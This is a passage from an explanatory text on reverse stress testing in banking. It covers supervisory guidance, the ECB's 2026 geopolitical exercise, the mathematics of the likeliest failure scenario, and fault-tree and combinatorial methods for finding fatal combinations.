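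If the board finds the risk too high, the bank needs a remedy it could realistically carry out in the little time a crisis might allow. The remedy can be a change to the business plan. A bank that would fail if one industry collapsed could lend less to that industry, which is usually more reliable than planning to sell the loans once trouble has started. Working backwards also helps a bank choose warning signs. If the path to failure begins with large depositors moving their money, the bank can track its largest deposits every day and decide in advance how large a fall would make it act.

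The FSA promised not to impose extra capital requirements directly because of the results, though it might raise a firm's requirement if the exercise revealed poor risk management in general. A bank that expected each scenario it found to raise its capital requirement would have a reason to find fewer of them. The FSA also planned to compare the results across firms, looking for a single event that could bring down several at once. Its example was the failure of a company that provides an outsourced service to many of them.

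Banks in the EU follow paragraphs 84 to 101 of the EBA's *Guidelines on stress testing*, which still apply. The procedure is similar, but the EBA puts more weight on interactions across types of risk, such as a shortage of cash that turns into a shortage of capital. It also wants banks to use reverse tests to build "near-default" scenarios for their recovery plans, which set out in advance how a bank would save itself in a crisis. If nothing can save the bank in a scenario, that scenario is little help in choosing between rescues, so a slightly milder one, in which the bank nearly fails, is a much better test of the plan.

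### How widely banks use reverse tests

According to the EBA's *Final report on guidelines on institutions’ stress testing*, a 2013 review of national supervisors in the EU found that only a few required reverse stress tests, and often only for recovery planning. The supervisors often saw little connection between banks' stress tests in general and senior managers' decisions, and the scenarios were still not severe enough.

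Banks seem to have moved faster. The Basel Committee surveyed 54 banks in 24 countries in 2016. Two-thirds of them ran reverse stress tests according to the report's summary, or nearly three-quarters according to its main text. The Committee called this surprising, since few supervisors ran such tests or required banks to. Perhaps many banks found the tests useful. The survey probably overstates how common the practice was among banks in general, because 20 of the 54 were among the world's most systemically important banks, which have unusually large risk departments.

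The survey also doesn't show how good the tests were. Banks most commonly set the breaking point at a minimum level of capital or liquidity. Some modelled a liquidity crisis or a breach of their own risk limits, which can happen long before a bank is in danger. Only about 20% regularly ran their capital and liquidity tests together or fully combined them, so most of the others would have struggled to find a failure in which losses start a run.

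### The European exercise of 2026

A much larger body of evidence came on 31 July 2026, when the ECB published the results of a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk. The ECB had announced on 12 December 2025 that 110 banks would run the test as part of their yearly assessment of how much capital they need, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB to conduct reverse geopolitical risk stress test* (2025). The test replaced a reverse test that the banks already had to run for their supervisor that year, so reverse stress testing was by then routine for large banks in the euro area.

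Every bank had to find a geopolitical scenario that would lower its CET1 ratio by at least 300 basis points. The ECB based this figure on the previous 15 to 20 years, which included the 2008 crisis and the euro area's debt crisis. In years when a banking sector in the EU lost capital, the median fall was around 225 to 250 basis points. The required fall was therefore somewhat larger than the fall in a typical bad year. About 20% of the banks chose an even larger one.

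A loss of 300 basis points is far from failure for most banks. A bank that starts with a capital ratio of 15% ends at 12%, about where Silicon Valley Bank stood at the end of 2022, and can stay in business unless confidence also collapses. The banks also counted the loss before any mitigating actions, whereas the FSA wanted scenarios in which a bank would fail even after taking them. The exercise can therefore show whether banks can work backwards from a loss to a believable cause, but not whether they can find what would make them fail. The shared target did allow the ECB to compare how severe a scenario each bank needed to reach the same loss.

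The banks had a lot of freedom within these limits. They used their own models and could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide help beyond what had already been approved. Each bank could name up to five trigger events and trace their effects through financial markets, the wider economy, and threats to safety and security, such as physical damage and cyberattacks.

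The most common triggers were military conflict, disrupted supply chains, sanctions, a loss of economic confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. The conflicts banks named most often included an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a trade dispute between China and the United States, and tension in the Taiwan Strait. Some banks described ordinary recessions and others described stagflation, in which prices rise while the economy shrinks. Interest rates rose in some scenarios and fell in others. A single scenario written by a supervisor for all banks could hardly have covered this variety.

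The banks mostly connected these events to their losses in ways that made economic sense. In many scenarios borrowers defaulted, especially in industries that depend on trade and energy. Where interest rates fell, banks earned less on their lending. But some banks' results did not fit their scenarios. In a few cases loan losses unexpectedly fell, and some scenarios had no clear connection to the bank's most exposed loans.

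The journalist Pielichata (2026) reported in *Crisis?* in June that the exercise had failed to foresee the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil, because some banks had concentrated mainly on tariffs. About a quarter of the banks did mention a conflict in the Middle East, including a closure of the strait, though it isn't clear how many wrote this before the crisis began. This criticism of the method is only partly fair. The ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to its own business, which need not be the most likely one. A bank with few customers who depend on Gulf oil may have had good reason to write about tariffs. But the episode shows that a bank should take little comfort from working through a single scenario, and the ECB urged banks to use several.

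### What a very harsh scenario means

Some banks needed much bigger shocks than others to lose 300 basis points. The ECB measured this by comparing each shock with the historical record for the same variable. If a bank's model predicts a loss of s basis points for every 1% fall in GDP, and nothing else matters, then

fall in GDP needed = 300 ÷ s.

A bank whose model puts s at 100 calculates that it would fail if GDP fell 3%. One whose model puts it at 30 calculates that it would take a fall of 10%, much deeper than the euro area's recession after 2008. The second bank may be safer because it lends mostly to customers who would keep paying in a slump. Its model may also underestimate how many of its borrowers would default, and the scenario alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

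In an ordinary stress test, the bad model would have produced a small loss, which looks like good news, but in a reverse test it produces an extreme scenario that a supervisor is likely to question. A supervisor with 110 results can start by examining the models of the banks that needed the most extreme scenarios. This may be one of the method's more useful side effects, and it doesn't depend on any of the scenarios happening.

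### The cyberattacks that cost nothing

The ECB also asked each bank to list up to five operational disruptions that could accompany its scenario. Of the 110 banks, 86 named cyberattacks, and 57 of those ranked them first. The second most common answer, given by 44 banks, was disruption at outside companies that provide services to the bank. Several of the 24 banks that left cyberattacks off their list had already included attacks on power grids or other infrastructure in their main scenario.

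These operational losses did not count towards the 300 basis points. A bank could name a cyberattack as its main disruption and still calculate its fall in capital as though its own computers had kept running. But a bank that can't process payments during a recession may alarm depositors who would have tolerated either problem alone. The list also fits the FSA's old concern about shared suppliers. If many of the 44 banks depend on the same few companies, an attack on one supplier could disrupt much of the banking system.

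### Losing capital without losing depositors

The liquidity results are the weakest part of the exercise. Banks report a liquidity coverage ratio, which compares the cash and easily sold assets they have with the money they would expect to lose over 30 days of stress:

liquidity coverage ratio = liquid assets ÷ expected net outflows over 30 days.

The median bank's liquidity coverage ratio, which must be at least 100%, started at 186% and was still at 163% after a year of the geopolitical crisis the bank had devised. A bank with those figures would see the same fall if its expected outflows rose by 14% and its liquid assets stayed the same. That is a mild reaction to a crisis in which the bank loses more capital than a banking sector does in a typical bad year.

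Some of this calm may be justified, because insured depositors have little reason to leave a bank that has not failed and still has plenty of capital. The ECB found that many banks had traced the effects on their liquidity reasonably well, but several showed almost no stress. A few banks projected that their foreign-currency liquidity would fall below 100%, while a number projected little or no change. Little or no change is particularly odd in a geopolitical crisis, when a European bank might have plenty of euros but find dollars hard to borrow.

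The ECB concluded that many banks' stress tests generally fail to capture how capital and liquidity problems affect each other. The Basel Committee had pointed to the same weakness in its survey ten years earlier. This is probably partly because one team usually models loan losses and another models deposits. Silicon Valley Bank separated its interest-rate and liquidity calculations in much the same way. A reverse test makes this gap easier to find only if both teams work on the same scenario and each team's results can change the other's.

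### When every bank has the same plan

The ECB asked the banks how they would limit the damage if their scenarios came true. For the banks that quantified their plans, the actions would recover a substantial share of the lost capital. Many banks had chosen the same actions.

| Mitigating action | Share of banks planning it | Possible problem if many banks do it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend or cut dividends | 59% | Investors become less willing to buy bank shares |
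| Reduce or stop new business | 50% | Borrowers cannot renew their loans, and more of them default |
| Sell loans or other assets | 40% | There are more sellers than buyers, and prices fall |
| Raise new capital | 22% | Banks compete for money from the same nervous investors |

Other planned actions depend much less on outside conditions. Cutting costs appeared in 44% of the plans, and improving computer security or recovery from cyberattacks appeared in 74%. A bank can restore its data from backups even if other banks are doing the same.

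Selling assets can be a sensible plan for a bank and still end up harming the banks that use it. Suppose a bank has €4.5 billion of capital and €50 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its CET1 ratio is 9%. It sells €10 billion of loans with a 100% risk weight, which reduces its risk-weighted assets to €40 billion. If buyers pay 99 cents on the euro, the bank loses €0.1 billion on the sale and its ratio rises to 11%.

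Now suppose the price drops by one cent for every bank that sells the same amount. With twenty sellers, buyers pay 80 cents. Each bank loses €2 billion and its ratio falls to 6.25%, so it would have been better off not selling.

The tipping point is easy to calculate. Let C be the bank's capital, R its risk-weighted assets, S the value of the loans it sells and d the discount that buyers demand. The sale leaves the ratio unchanged when

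(C − dS) ÷ (R − S) = C ÷ R,

which simplifies to d = C ÷ R. Selling loans of this kind therefore helps only while the discount is smaller than the bank's capital ratio, which is 9% here. Eight banks could sell and all come out slightly stronger, but if ten sold, they would all come out weaker. Weak banks are in the worst position, because they most need the sale to work and have the lowest ratios, so even a small discount does them harm.

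About 44 of the 110 banks planned to sell assets. They had written different scenarios, so they would not all sell in the same crisis, and they would not all sell the same things. But a war or an energy shortage large enough to lower one big bank's capital ratio by 300 basis points would probably hurt many others. The ECB considered most of the plans plausible in isolation but warned that some were too optimistic about a crisis in which many banks acted at once. In its press release, the ECB (2026) singled out banks that expected to sell loans or raise capital at ambitious prices in bad markets. No crisis has yet forced these banks to carry out their plans together, so nobody knows how much of the promised capital they would recover.

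Supervisors will take up the weaknesses with each bank. Serious faults could count against a bank's governance and so affect one of its capital requirements, but the loss in its scenario will not affect the separate guidance on extra capital that supervisors base on stress tests. Talking to banks one at a time will help with plans that were unrealistic from the start, but it is less suited to plans that fail only because other banks intend to do the same thing. Supervisors could test those plans by adding up all the banks' intended sales, estimating how far prices would fall, and giving each bank the lower prices to see whether its plan still works. The banks cannot do this themselves because they don't see each other's plans.

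## The mathematics of the most plausible breaking scenario

The mortgage lender in the previous section found one mix of defaults and falling house prices that would break it. If it has a formula for its losses and a probability distribution for its risk factors, it can calculate which breaking mix is most likely.

### The problem and its simplest answer

As before, x is a scenario, L(x) is the loss it causes, and ℓ is the breaking point. Write f(x) for the probability density at x, which measures how likely the risk factors are to end up close to x. The problem is to

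maximise f(x) over all x with L(x) ≥ ℓ.

*Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang, 2013) calls the solution the most likely loss scenario. Other writers call it the "design point", a term from structural engineering for the point at which a structure is most likely to fail.

The problem has an exact answer if the factors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the loss is a weighted sum of them. Measure each factor as a departure from its expected value, so that its mean is zero. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, a table of how much each factor varies and how the factors move together. Let a be the list of weights, so that the loss is a′x, meaning each factor times its weight, added up. The normal density is proportional to

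exp(−½ x′Σ⁻¹x),

so the likeliest breaking scenario is the one with the smallest x′Σ⁻¹x. It must lie exactly at the breaking point, where a′x = ℓ. If the loss were any bigger, shrinking every factor slightly would give a likelier scenario that still broke the bank.

Along the boundary a′x = ℓ, the quantity x′Σ⁻¹x is smallest where its slope, 2Σ⁻¹x, points in the same direction as a. Anywhere else, sliding along the boundary would reduce it. So x = cΣa for some number c, and putting this into a′x = ℓ gives c = ℓ ÷ (a′Σa). The answer is

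x* = ℓΣa ÷ (a′Σa).

The term Σa holds each factor's covariance with the loss. A factor that causes the bank no direct loss will therefore still move in the most plausible breaking scenario if it usually moves with one that causes direct losses.

The quantity √(x′Σ⁻¹x) is the scenario's Mahalanobis distance from normal conditions. For one factor, it is the size of the move in standard deviations. For several factors, it also accounts for their correlations. Suppose two factors have a correlation of 0.5 and each moves by three standard deviations. The distance is 3.46 if they move in the same direction and 6 if they move in opposite directions, against their usual pattern.

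The likeliest breaking scenario lies at a distance of

d = ℓ ÷ √(a′Σa).

Since √(a′Σa) is the standard deviation of the loss, d is the number of standard deviations of loss that the bank can absorb. The probability of failure is the probability that a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than d standard deviations.

### An example with two factors

Let x₁ be a rise in unemployment and x₂ a fall in house prices, both in standard deviations. The loss is L = x₁ + x₂ and the breaking point is 6.

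If the factors are independent, a′Σa = 1 + 1 = 2. The formula gives x* = (3, 3), at a distance of 6 ÷ √2 ≈ 4.24. Either factor alone would have to move six standard deviations, where the density is about 8,000 times lower than at x*.

If the factors have a correlation of 0.5, a′Σa rises to 3. The distance to the most likely breaking scenario falls to 6 ÷ √3 = 3.46, and failure becomes about 24 times as likely. The scenario itself is still (3, 3), so someone who saw only the scenario would not notice the change.

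Now make the factors independent again and let them interact, as they did for the mortgage lender:

L = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂.

The bank breaks when (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) = 7. The nearest such point to the origin is x₁ = x₂ = √7 − 1 ≈ 1.65, at a distance of about 2.33.

| Loss | Correlation | Likeliest breaking scenario | Distance | Chance of failure | Move needed from one factor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
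| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 1 in 90,000 | 6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | (3, 3) | 3.46 | 1 in 3,800 | 6 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ | 0 | (1.65, 1.65) | 2.33 | 1 in 130 | 6 |

(In the last row the boundary is curved, so the chance of failure comes from adding up the density over the whole failure region instead of from the distance.)

The interaction makes failure nearly 700 times as likely as in the first row, but the last column doesn't change because the term x₁x₂ is zero whenever either factor is zero. A bank that tested unemployment and house prices separately would therefore get the same results with and without the interaction, however many tests it ran.

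### Keeping the factors on their adverse side

The formula with the interaction also has an absurd solution. When both factors equal −3.65, unemployment is extremely low and house prices are soaring, yet the formula again gives a loss of 6 because the product of two negative numbers is positive. This solution is at a distance of 5.16, so the genuine one is nearer here. But a search that started near the absurd solution could still stop there, and with another formula the absurd solution might be the nearer one. The usual remedy is to restrict each factor to its adverse side, which here means x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.

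*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) uses restrictions of this kind in a framework designed with the ECB's 2026 exercise in mind. A scenario consists of a level of geopolitical tension and a set of economic factors. The loss function converts these into default rates and losses on defaulted loans for each industry, and then into a CET1 ratio. The search considers only scenarios in which tension rises, and it can also exclude those in which borrowers become safer.

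Their breaking point needs correcting before a bank uses it. They set it at 97% of the starting CET1 ratio and treat this as the counterpart of the ECB's 300 basis point fall, but for a bank that starts at 15% it is a fall of only 45 basis points. In the normal, linear case the distance is proportional to ℓ, so the search would return a scenario less than a sixth as extreme as the one the ECB wanted.

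Restricting factors to adverse moves is safe only when people know which direction is adverse. Interest rates have no fixed adverse direction, as Silicon Valley Bank showed. Even a factor with an obvious good direction may move that way in the most likely failure. Glasserman and colleagues studied a portfolio with half its money in pounds and the rest spread equally over the Australian dollar, the euro, the yen and the Swiss franc. In the most likely large monthly loss, the other four currencies fell by between 4% and 6% against the US dollar, but the yen rose by 1%, which earned the portfolio money. The scenario included this gain because the yen had tended to rise in the months when the pound fell furthest. A designer who allowed only falling currencies would have ruled this scenario out.

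### The worst loss within a plausible range

The same mathematics works with the two conditions swapped. Instead of fixing the loss and finding the most plausible scenario, the tester can fix a limit k on implausibility and find the worst loss:

maximise L(x) over all x within a distance of k.

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) developed this version in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*. In the normal, linear case, the worst loss is k√(a′Σa), and setting k = ℓ ÷ √(a′Σa) gives x* again. The choice between the two problems depends on whether people find it easier to agree on what counts as failure or on what is too far-fetched to consider.

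Breuer and colleagues compared this search with a hand-picked scenario. They modelled a bank with 100 one-year loans of €10,000 each, either in euros or in Swiss francs, and an expected profit of about €16,000. The risk factors were GDP, interest rates at home and abroad, and the exchange rate. In the hand-picked scenario, GDP shrank by 3%, a very rare event in their model, at a distance of 5.42. They then searched for the worst scenario at the same distance.

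| Loans | Expected profit | After GDP falls 3% | In the equally plausible worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francs, weaker borrowers | €16,001 | €15,950 | −€98,101 |
| Francs, stronger borrowers | €15,999 | €15,870 | −€95,591 |
| Euros, weaker borrowers | €16,000 | €14,249 | €13,291 |
| Euros, stronger borrowers | €16,000 | €15,811 | €15,626 |

The recession is a reasonable test for loans in euros, where the worst case is only slightly worse, but it is useless for loans in francs. With franc loans, the recession barely hurts the bank, whereas an equally plausible scenario in which the franc becomes much stronger costs it more than the €80,000 of capital that regulators required against these loans. A stronger franc increases what the borrowers owe in euros until many of them default.

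The worst direction also depended on how far the search went. For the weaker borrowers with loans in francs, the worst scenario within a distance of 2 was a weaker franc, since the bank earned its margin in francs and would get fewer euros for it. Within a distance of 4, the worst scenario was a much stronger franc. For the stronger borrowers, this switch came somewhere between 4 and 6. A bank that considered only moderate shocks would have protected itself against the small loss from a weaker franc while missing the risk of ruin from a much stronger franc.

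In the hand-picked scenario, Breuer and colleagues set the other factors to their expected values given the fall in GDP. They proved that, for normal and other elliptical distributions, setting the unspecified factors this way makes a partly specified scenario as plausible as possible. In the two-factor example with a correlation of 0.5, suppose a designer specifies a rise in unemployment of six standard deviations. The most likely accompanying fall in house prices is three standard deviations, which gives the scenario a distance of 6. Holding house prices constant instead makes the scenario both milder and less plausible, with a distance of 6.93. Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, use the same principle to estimate how other markets would move after a shock to one of them.

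Breuer and colleagues measure how much each factor matters in a scenario by moving it alone to its worst-case value and dividing the resulting loss by the scenario's total loss. The shares always add up to 100% only if the factors do not interact. In the two-factor example with the interaction, each factor alone accounts for 27% of the loss, so 45% appears only when both move. For weaker borrowers with loans in francs, the shares at a distance of 4 added up to about 66%, so about a third of the loss came from the factors moving together. A shortfall like this is a reason to examine pairs and larger groups of factors.

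### Why the number of factors matters

Breuer and colleagues define their plausible range by distance because defining it by probability makes the maximum loss depend on the number of factors in the model. Earlier researchers had set the range to contain a fixed probability, such as 95%. If two risk managers do this for the same bonds, one with a model of 150 factors and the other with a more detailed model of 310, the second calculates a maximum loss 1.4 times as high. With more factors there are more ways for something to be unusual, so the range has to extend further to contain 95% of outcomes.

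The plausibility score that Hurlin and colleagues suggest has a similar weakness. It is the probability of a joint shock at least as far from normal as the scenario, in any direction. For two independent factors and a distance of 4.24, the score is about one in 8,100. Adding eight factors that have no effect on the bank raises it to about one in 18, though the scenario is the same and the chance of failure is still one in 90,000. The score can rank scenarios within one model, but it is not comparable between models of different sizes and is not the probability of failure.

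### Using past losses instead of a formula

A normal distribution usually makes extreme events in financial markets look too rare. Glasserman and colleagues therefore start from the data. They take the past periods in which the portfolio lost at least ℓ and average what each factor did. This average tends to overshoot, because some of those losses were much bigger than ℓ, while the likeliest breaking scenario lies right at ℓ. The correction depends on the tails of the distribution, meaning how quickly extreme moves become rare. For a common family of fat-tailed distributions, they multiply the average by

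(ν − 1) ÷ ν,

where a lower ν means fatter tails. Market data often fit values of ν between 5 and 7, so the correction shrinks the average by 14% to 20%.

They also use a technique called empirical likelihood to put a margin of uncertainty around the answer. This involves looking for weights on the past bad periods that make their weighted average equal a candidate scenario. The candidate is credible if nearly equal weights achieve this, but not if nearly all the weight has to go on one or two periods.

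The method needs enough bad periods to average. The currency portfolio had 143 months of data, and the researchers used the worst 5% of losses, so the surprising result about the yen rests on about seven months. Their simulations show that having so few losses can make the margin of uncertainty unreliable. With five factors and ten large losses, a region that should have contained the right answer 95% of the time contained it only 25% to 31% of the time. With 500 large losses, it contained the answer about as often as it should, but few banks have had that many.

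If the bank has never suffered a loss as large as ℓ, there is nothing to average. Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, deals with this case by stretching the observations that do exist. Each observation is a list of factor values z₁, z₂ and so on, none of them negative. The method multiplies the largest value by a chosen number s and the others by less:

new zⱼ = zⱼ × s^κⱼ, where κⱼ = log(1 + zⱼ) ÷ log(1 + largest z).

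If an observation is (8, 2) and s = 2.25, the first factor is multiplied by the full 2.25 and becomes 18. For the second, κ is log 3 ÷ log 9, or one half, so it is multiplied by √2.25 = 1.5 and becomes 3. The tester stretches every observation in this way, runs the results through the loss function, and keeps those that cause a loss above ℓ.

The justification comes from large deviations theory, the branch of probability that deals with very rare events. When a very large loss occurs, the factors are nearly always close to the configuration most likely to produce it. Deo proves that, under certain assumptions, the stretching makes large losses more common without changing which configurations are most likely to produce them. Normally, 1,000 observations would not be expected to include anything much rarer than a one-in-1,000 event. A stretch that turns 1,000 into 1,000^1.5 would extend the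 range to events of around one in 32,000.

Deo tested the method on simulated networks, using a million draws from the true distribution as a benchmark. The first network had 30 reinsurers sharing the losses on ten insured objects. Deo gave the method between 250 and 1,000 observations and compared it with two simpler ones. One reused the large losses in the sample, and the other generated scenarios from a Gaussian copula, a standard way to model how factors move together. Neither simpler method produced any scenarios with losses above the level that only one draw in 1,000 exceeds, even though the copula model generated 100,000 scenarios. The stretched observations came close to the true distribution of losses and gave roughly the right share of firms in distress and the right concentration of losses among them.

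The second network had 20 outside sources of loss and 30 banks that owed one another money, so one bank's failure to pay could cause another's. At the milder one-in-100 level, stretching was the most accurate of the three methods whether the banks all dealt with one another, with a core group, or through a single hub.

These results are encouraging, but the test conditions suited the method. The simulated data had the kind of tails that the theory assumes, and losses grew with the shocks in the regular way it requires. The formula also barely stretches values near zero, so a factor that has hardly moved in any observation will hardly move in the generated scenarios. The method can therefore produce larger versions of the disasters in the data, but not a disaster that begins with something new.

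### When one answer hides the others

A search for the single most likely failure scenario can miss others that are almost as likely. Suppose changes in interest rates are normally distributed around zero, and a bank fails if rates rise by at least 3 standard deviations or fall by at least 3.1. The search returns only the rise, because the smaller change is more likely. But the fall accounts for about 42% of the bank's risk of failure, and that risk would remain if the bank protected itself only against the rise.

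Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, found something similar in a real bank's portfolio of five currencies. In daily data from 2008 to 2020, large losses sometimes came with rises in the exchange rates for the Canadian and Australian dollars and sometimes with falls. Most of the losses with falls were between December 2015 and February 2016 or after March 2020. When the density of breaking scenarios has two peaks, the usual definition selects only the higher one. To avoid this, Zhou and Nolde use a statistical model to sort the days into two groups, then search each group separately.

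Hurlin and colleagues keep a single distribution but look for several breaking scenarios. They start the search from many different points, since a search that stops at one peak may miss the others. They then collect every breaking scenario whose squared distance exceeds that of the likeliest one by no more than a chosen amount ε. Under a normal distribution, each of these scenarios has a density at least e^(−ε/2) times that of the likeliest. This leaves far too many scenarios for a board to discuss, so they select a shorter list, typically of five to twelve. They begin with the likeliest and repeatedly add the scenario that differs most from those already chosen.

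They also suggest fixing the level of geopolitical tension at several values and finding, for each one, the most likely economic conditions that would make the bank fail. In the two-factor example with the interaction, x₂ must reach 2.5 if x₁ is 1, 1.33 if x₁ is 2, and only a fairly ordinary 0.75 if x₁ is 3. A board can use such a list during a crisis to see how much else would have to go wrong for the bank to fail.

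Another approach simulates many futures and keeps all the bad ones, which avoids the search. Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024), in *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, did this with an ECB model of 19 euro-area economies and about 90 banks, including feedback between the banks and the economy. They started the simulations from the end of 2022 and kept every one in which the banking system's overall CET1 ratio dropped below 10%.

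| Time allowed | Chance of falling below 10% | Typical route |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2% | A surge in inflation, sharply higher interest rates and falling bond and share prices |
| Three years | 2.8% | A deep recession with rising unemployment |
| Five years | 9% | A longer recession |

A tester who looked only three years ahead, the horizon of most official tests, would have concluded that the danger was a recession and missed the faster route through inflation. Few simulations reached the threshold within a year, so Aikman and colleagues warn against reading much into them, but the worst tenth of all one-year outcomes also followed the inflation route. The five-year figure is probably too high, since the banks in the model can't raise new capital. The simulations also show a tipping point. A moderately worse economy did the banks little harm while they were strong, but once their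 capital was low enough, even a slightly worse economy caused large further losses.

Simulation works well when there is feedback and there are multiple routes to failure, but it is inefficient because nothing goes wrong in most runs. If the chance of failure in each run is one in 90,000, the tester would need about nine million runs to see 100 failures.

It can also produce more scenarios than anyone can use. *Designing Market Shock Scenarios* (Abdymomunov, Duan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to reduce the number for the Federal Reserve's market shock, which covers around 20,000 risk factors. The researchers take thousands of historical moves in eight main factors, such as American share prices and the price of gold, and use statistical models to estimate the moves in the other factors. They keep the scenarios that cause the worst 1% of results for each bank. An algorithm then groups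 similar scenarios and picks one to represent each group.

Doing this bank by bank matters because one bank's losses and another's gains from the same scenario would partly cancel out in a total. Abdymomunov and colleagues also found that they could leave out most of the detail when calculating losses, because 12 of around 100 yield curves (sets of interest rates for different lengths of loan) accounted for about 70% of the banks' combined exposure. But they chose the 12 by moving all rates up or down by the same amount, so they could have excluded from the start a curve that matters only when it moves differently from the rest.

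### What all of these methods need

All these methods need a loss function. If the tester leaves out the interaction in the two-factor example, the most likely failure appears to be 4.24 standard deviations away when it is 2.33, and a better search won't correct the error. The parts of a loss function that describe how one problem makes another worse are hard to estimate because their effects appear only when both problems happen at once.

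The methods also need a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of factors. This can come from a formula, from simulations or directly from past data. Even a simple version for the 28 variables in the Federal Reserve's scenario requires 378 pairwise correlations, and correlations estimated in calm years may not hold in a crisis.

Using the wrong distribution does not always change the scenario. In the earlier example of two uncorrelated factors with no interaction, suppose the normal distribution is replaced with a fat-tailed one that has ν = 5, close to what Glasserman and colleagues estimated for weekly share prices. The likeliest breaking scenario is still (3, 3), but the chance of failure rises from one in 90,000 to about one in 720. This also supports the FSA's decision to accept rankings in place of probabilities, since a bank may identify its likeliest route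 to failure quite well and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about how likely it is.

The joint distribution is hardest to estimate for factors that seldom move. To include geopolitical tension, Hurlin and colleagues recommend an index that counts newspaper articles about wars, military threats and terrorism. The index covers many years, so a bank can estimate how tension has moved with interest rates or energy prices. Those estimates come from past conflicts, so they may be a poor guide to a new kind of conflict.

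## Searching for fatal combinations without a probability model

The calculations in the previous section need a formula for losses and a probability for every combination of factors. Often neither exists. Some factors are yes-or-no events, such as the outbreak of a war, and there may be too few past cases to estimate their probability. The only way to find out whether such conditions lead to failure may be to run a simulator, which gives a result for any scenario but no formula, or to ask people who know the system.

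Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. The number of ways to choose k conditions from n is

n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!),

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Counting combinations of every size, including none at all, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. If a simulator takes a minute for each, the pairs take about three hours, the triples 19 hours and the full set two years. If each combination needs a day's discussion among experts, even the pairs take about nine months.

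### Fault trees

A fault tree works back from a failure to its causes, much as a reverse stress test does. According to Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, engineers at Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s to study a ballistic missile. The analyst writes the failure at the top, asks what could directly cause it, then asks the same about each cause and stops at "basic events" that need no further explanation. Gates connect the levels. An OR gate means any one of the causes is enough, an AND gate means all of them must happen, and a voting gate means at least a certain number must happen.

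Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a computer with two computing units, each with its own processor, that share a power supply and three memory units. A bus carries data between the parts. The computer fails in use if the bus fails or both computing units fail. A computing unit fails if its processor fails, the power supply fails, or at least two memory units fail.

A cut set is any set of basic events that causes the failure at the top. A minimal cut set would no longer do so if any one event were removed. To find the minimal cut sets, write "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication. With C₁ and C₂ for the processors, P for the power supply and M for the loss of two memory units, both computing units fail when

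(C₁ + P + M) × (C₂ + P + M).

Multiplying out gives nine combinations. One is C₁P, a failed processor and a failed power supply, but P is enough by itself, so the analyst crosses out C₁P. Crossing out every combination that contains a smaller cut set leaves P, M and C₁C₂. There are three ways to lose two memory units, and a bus failure is a cut set by itself.

| Minimal cut set | Number of such sets |
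|---|---|
| The bus | 1 |
| The power supply | 1 |
| Both processors | 1 |
| Any two memory units | 3 |

These six sets account for every way the computer can fail, although its seven components can fail in 127 combinations. They also show a weakness in the design, which is that a second processor does not help if the power supply fails.

The same list helps with prevention, because ruling out the failure requires preventing at least one event in every minimal cut set. *BFL* (2022), which develops a logical language for questions about fault trees, gives an example with two minimal cut sets of two events each. There are four ways to choose one event from each set, and any of them is enough, so people can choose the events that are cheapest or easiest to prevent.

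Engineers have long used fault trees, but NASA avoided calculating the odds of mission success for years. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that a NASA calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home, and that this put the agency off such calculations until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The handbook's foreword concludes from two decades of later use, mostly in the nuclear industry, that several likely and nearly harmless events happening together are often more dangerous than a single rare disaster.

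A fault tree contains only the events that somebody thought of. Chemical engineers partly remedy this with a hazard and operability study. They combine guidewords such as "no" or "insufficient" with each quantity in the plant, such as coolant, and ask what each phrase would mean for each part of the plant. This is tedious, but it forces people to consider events that nobody would have suggested otherwise.

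Shared causes are another problem. If each processor has a 1% chance of failing in a year and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. If a tenth of each processor's failures come from a manufacturing fault that stops both, the chance rises to about one in 900. The minimal cut set is the same in either case, so the analyst has to add the shared fault to the tree as a separate event.

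The tree also cannot contain a loop, such as losses that start a run, which then causes more losses. An analyst has to cut the loop somewhere or draw it out as a series of steps.

Finally, standard fault trees assume that an extra failure never helps. Engineers can usually rely on this assumption, and Ruijters and Stoelinga note that a tree that violates it often contains a mistake. In finance the assumption often fails. For example, a fall in interest rates that hurts many banks can rescue one whose bonds have lost value.

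Large fault trees can have too many minimal cut sets to read. A system that fails whenever any ten of 20 conditions hold has 184,756. Analysts often concentrate on the smallest sets. They can also use the tree after an accident to work out what caused it. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows how to use minimal cut sets to find the causes of a particular failure.

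### Combinatorial testing

Someone who doesn't know how a system fails cannot draw its fault tree, but may still be able to test it. Combinatorial testing needs a list of factors, a few values for each, and a way to run the tests. It comes from software, where a fault may appear only when two settings coincide. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a program that fails when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

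The method saves effort because a single run tests many pairs at once. Here are four runs for an invented bank with three yes-or-no conditions:

| Run | Interest rates jump | Depositors leave | Property prices crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

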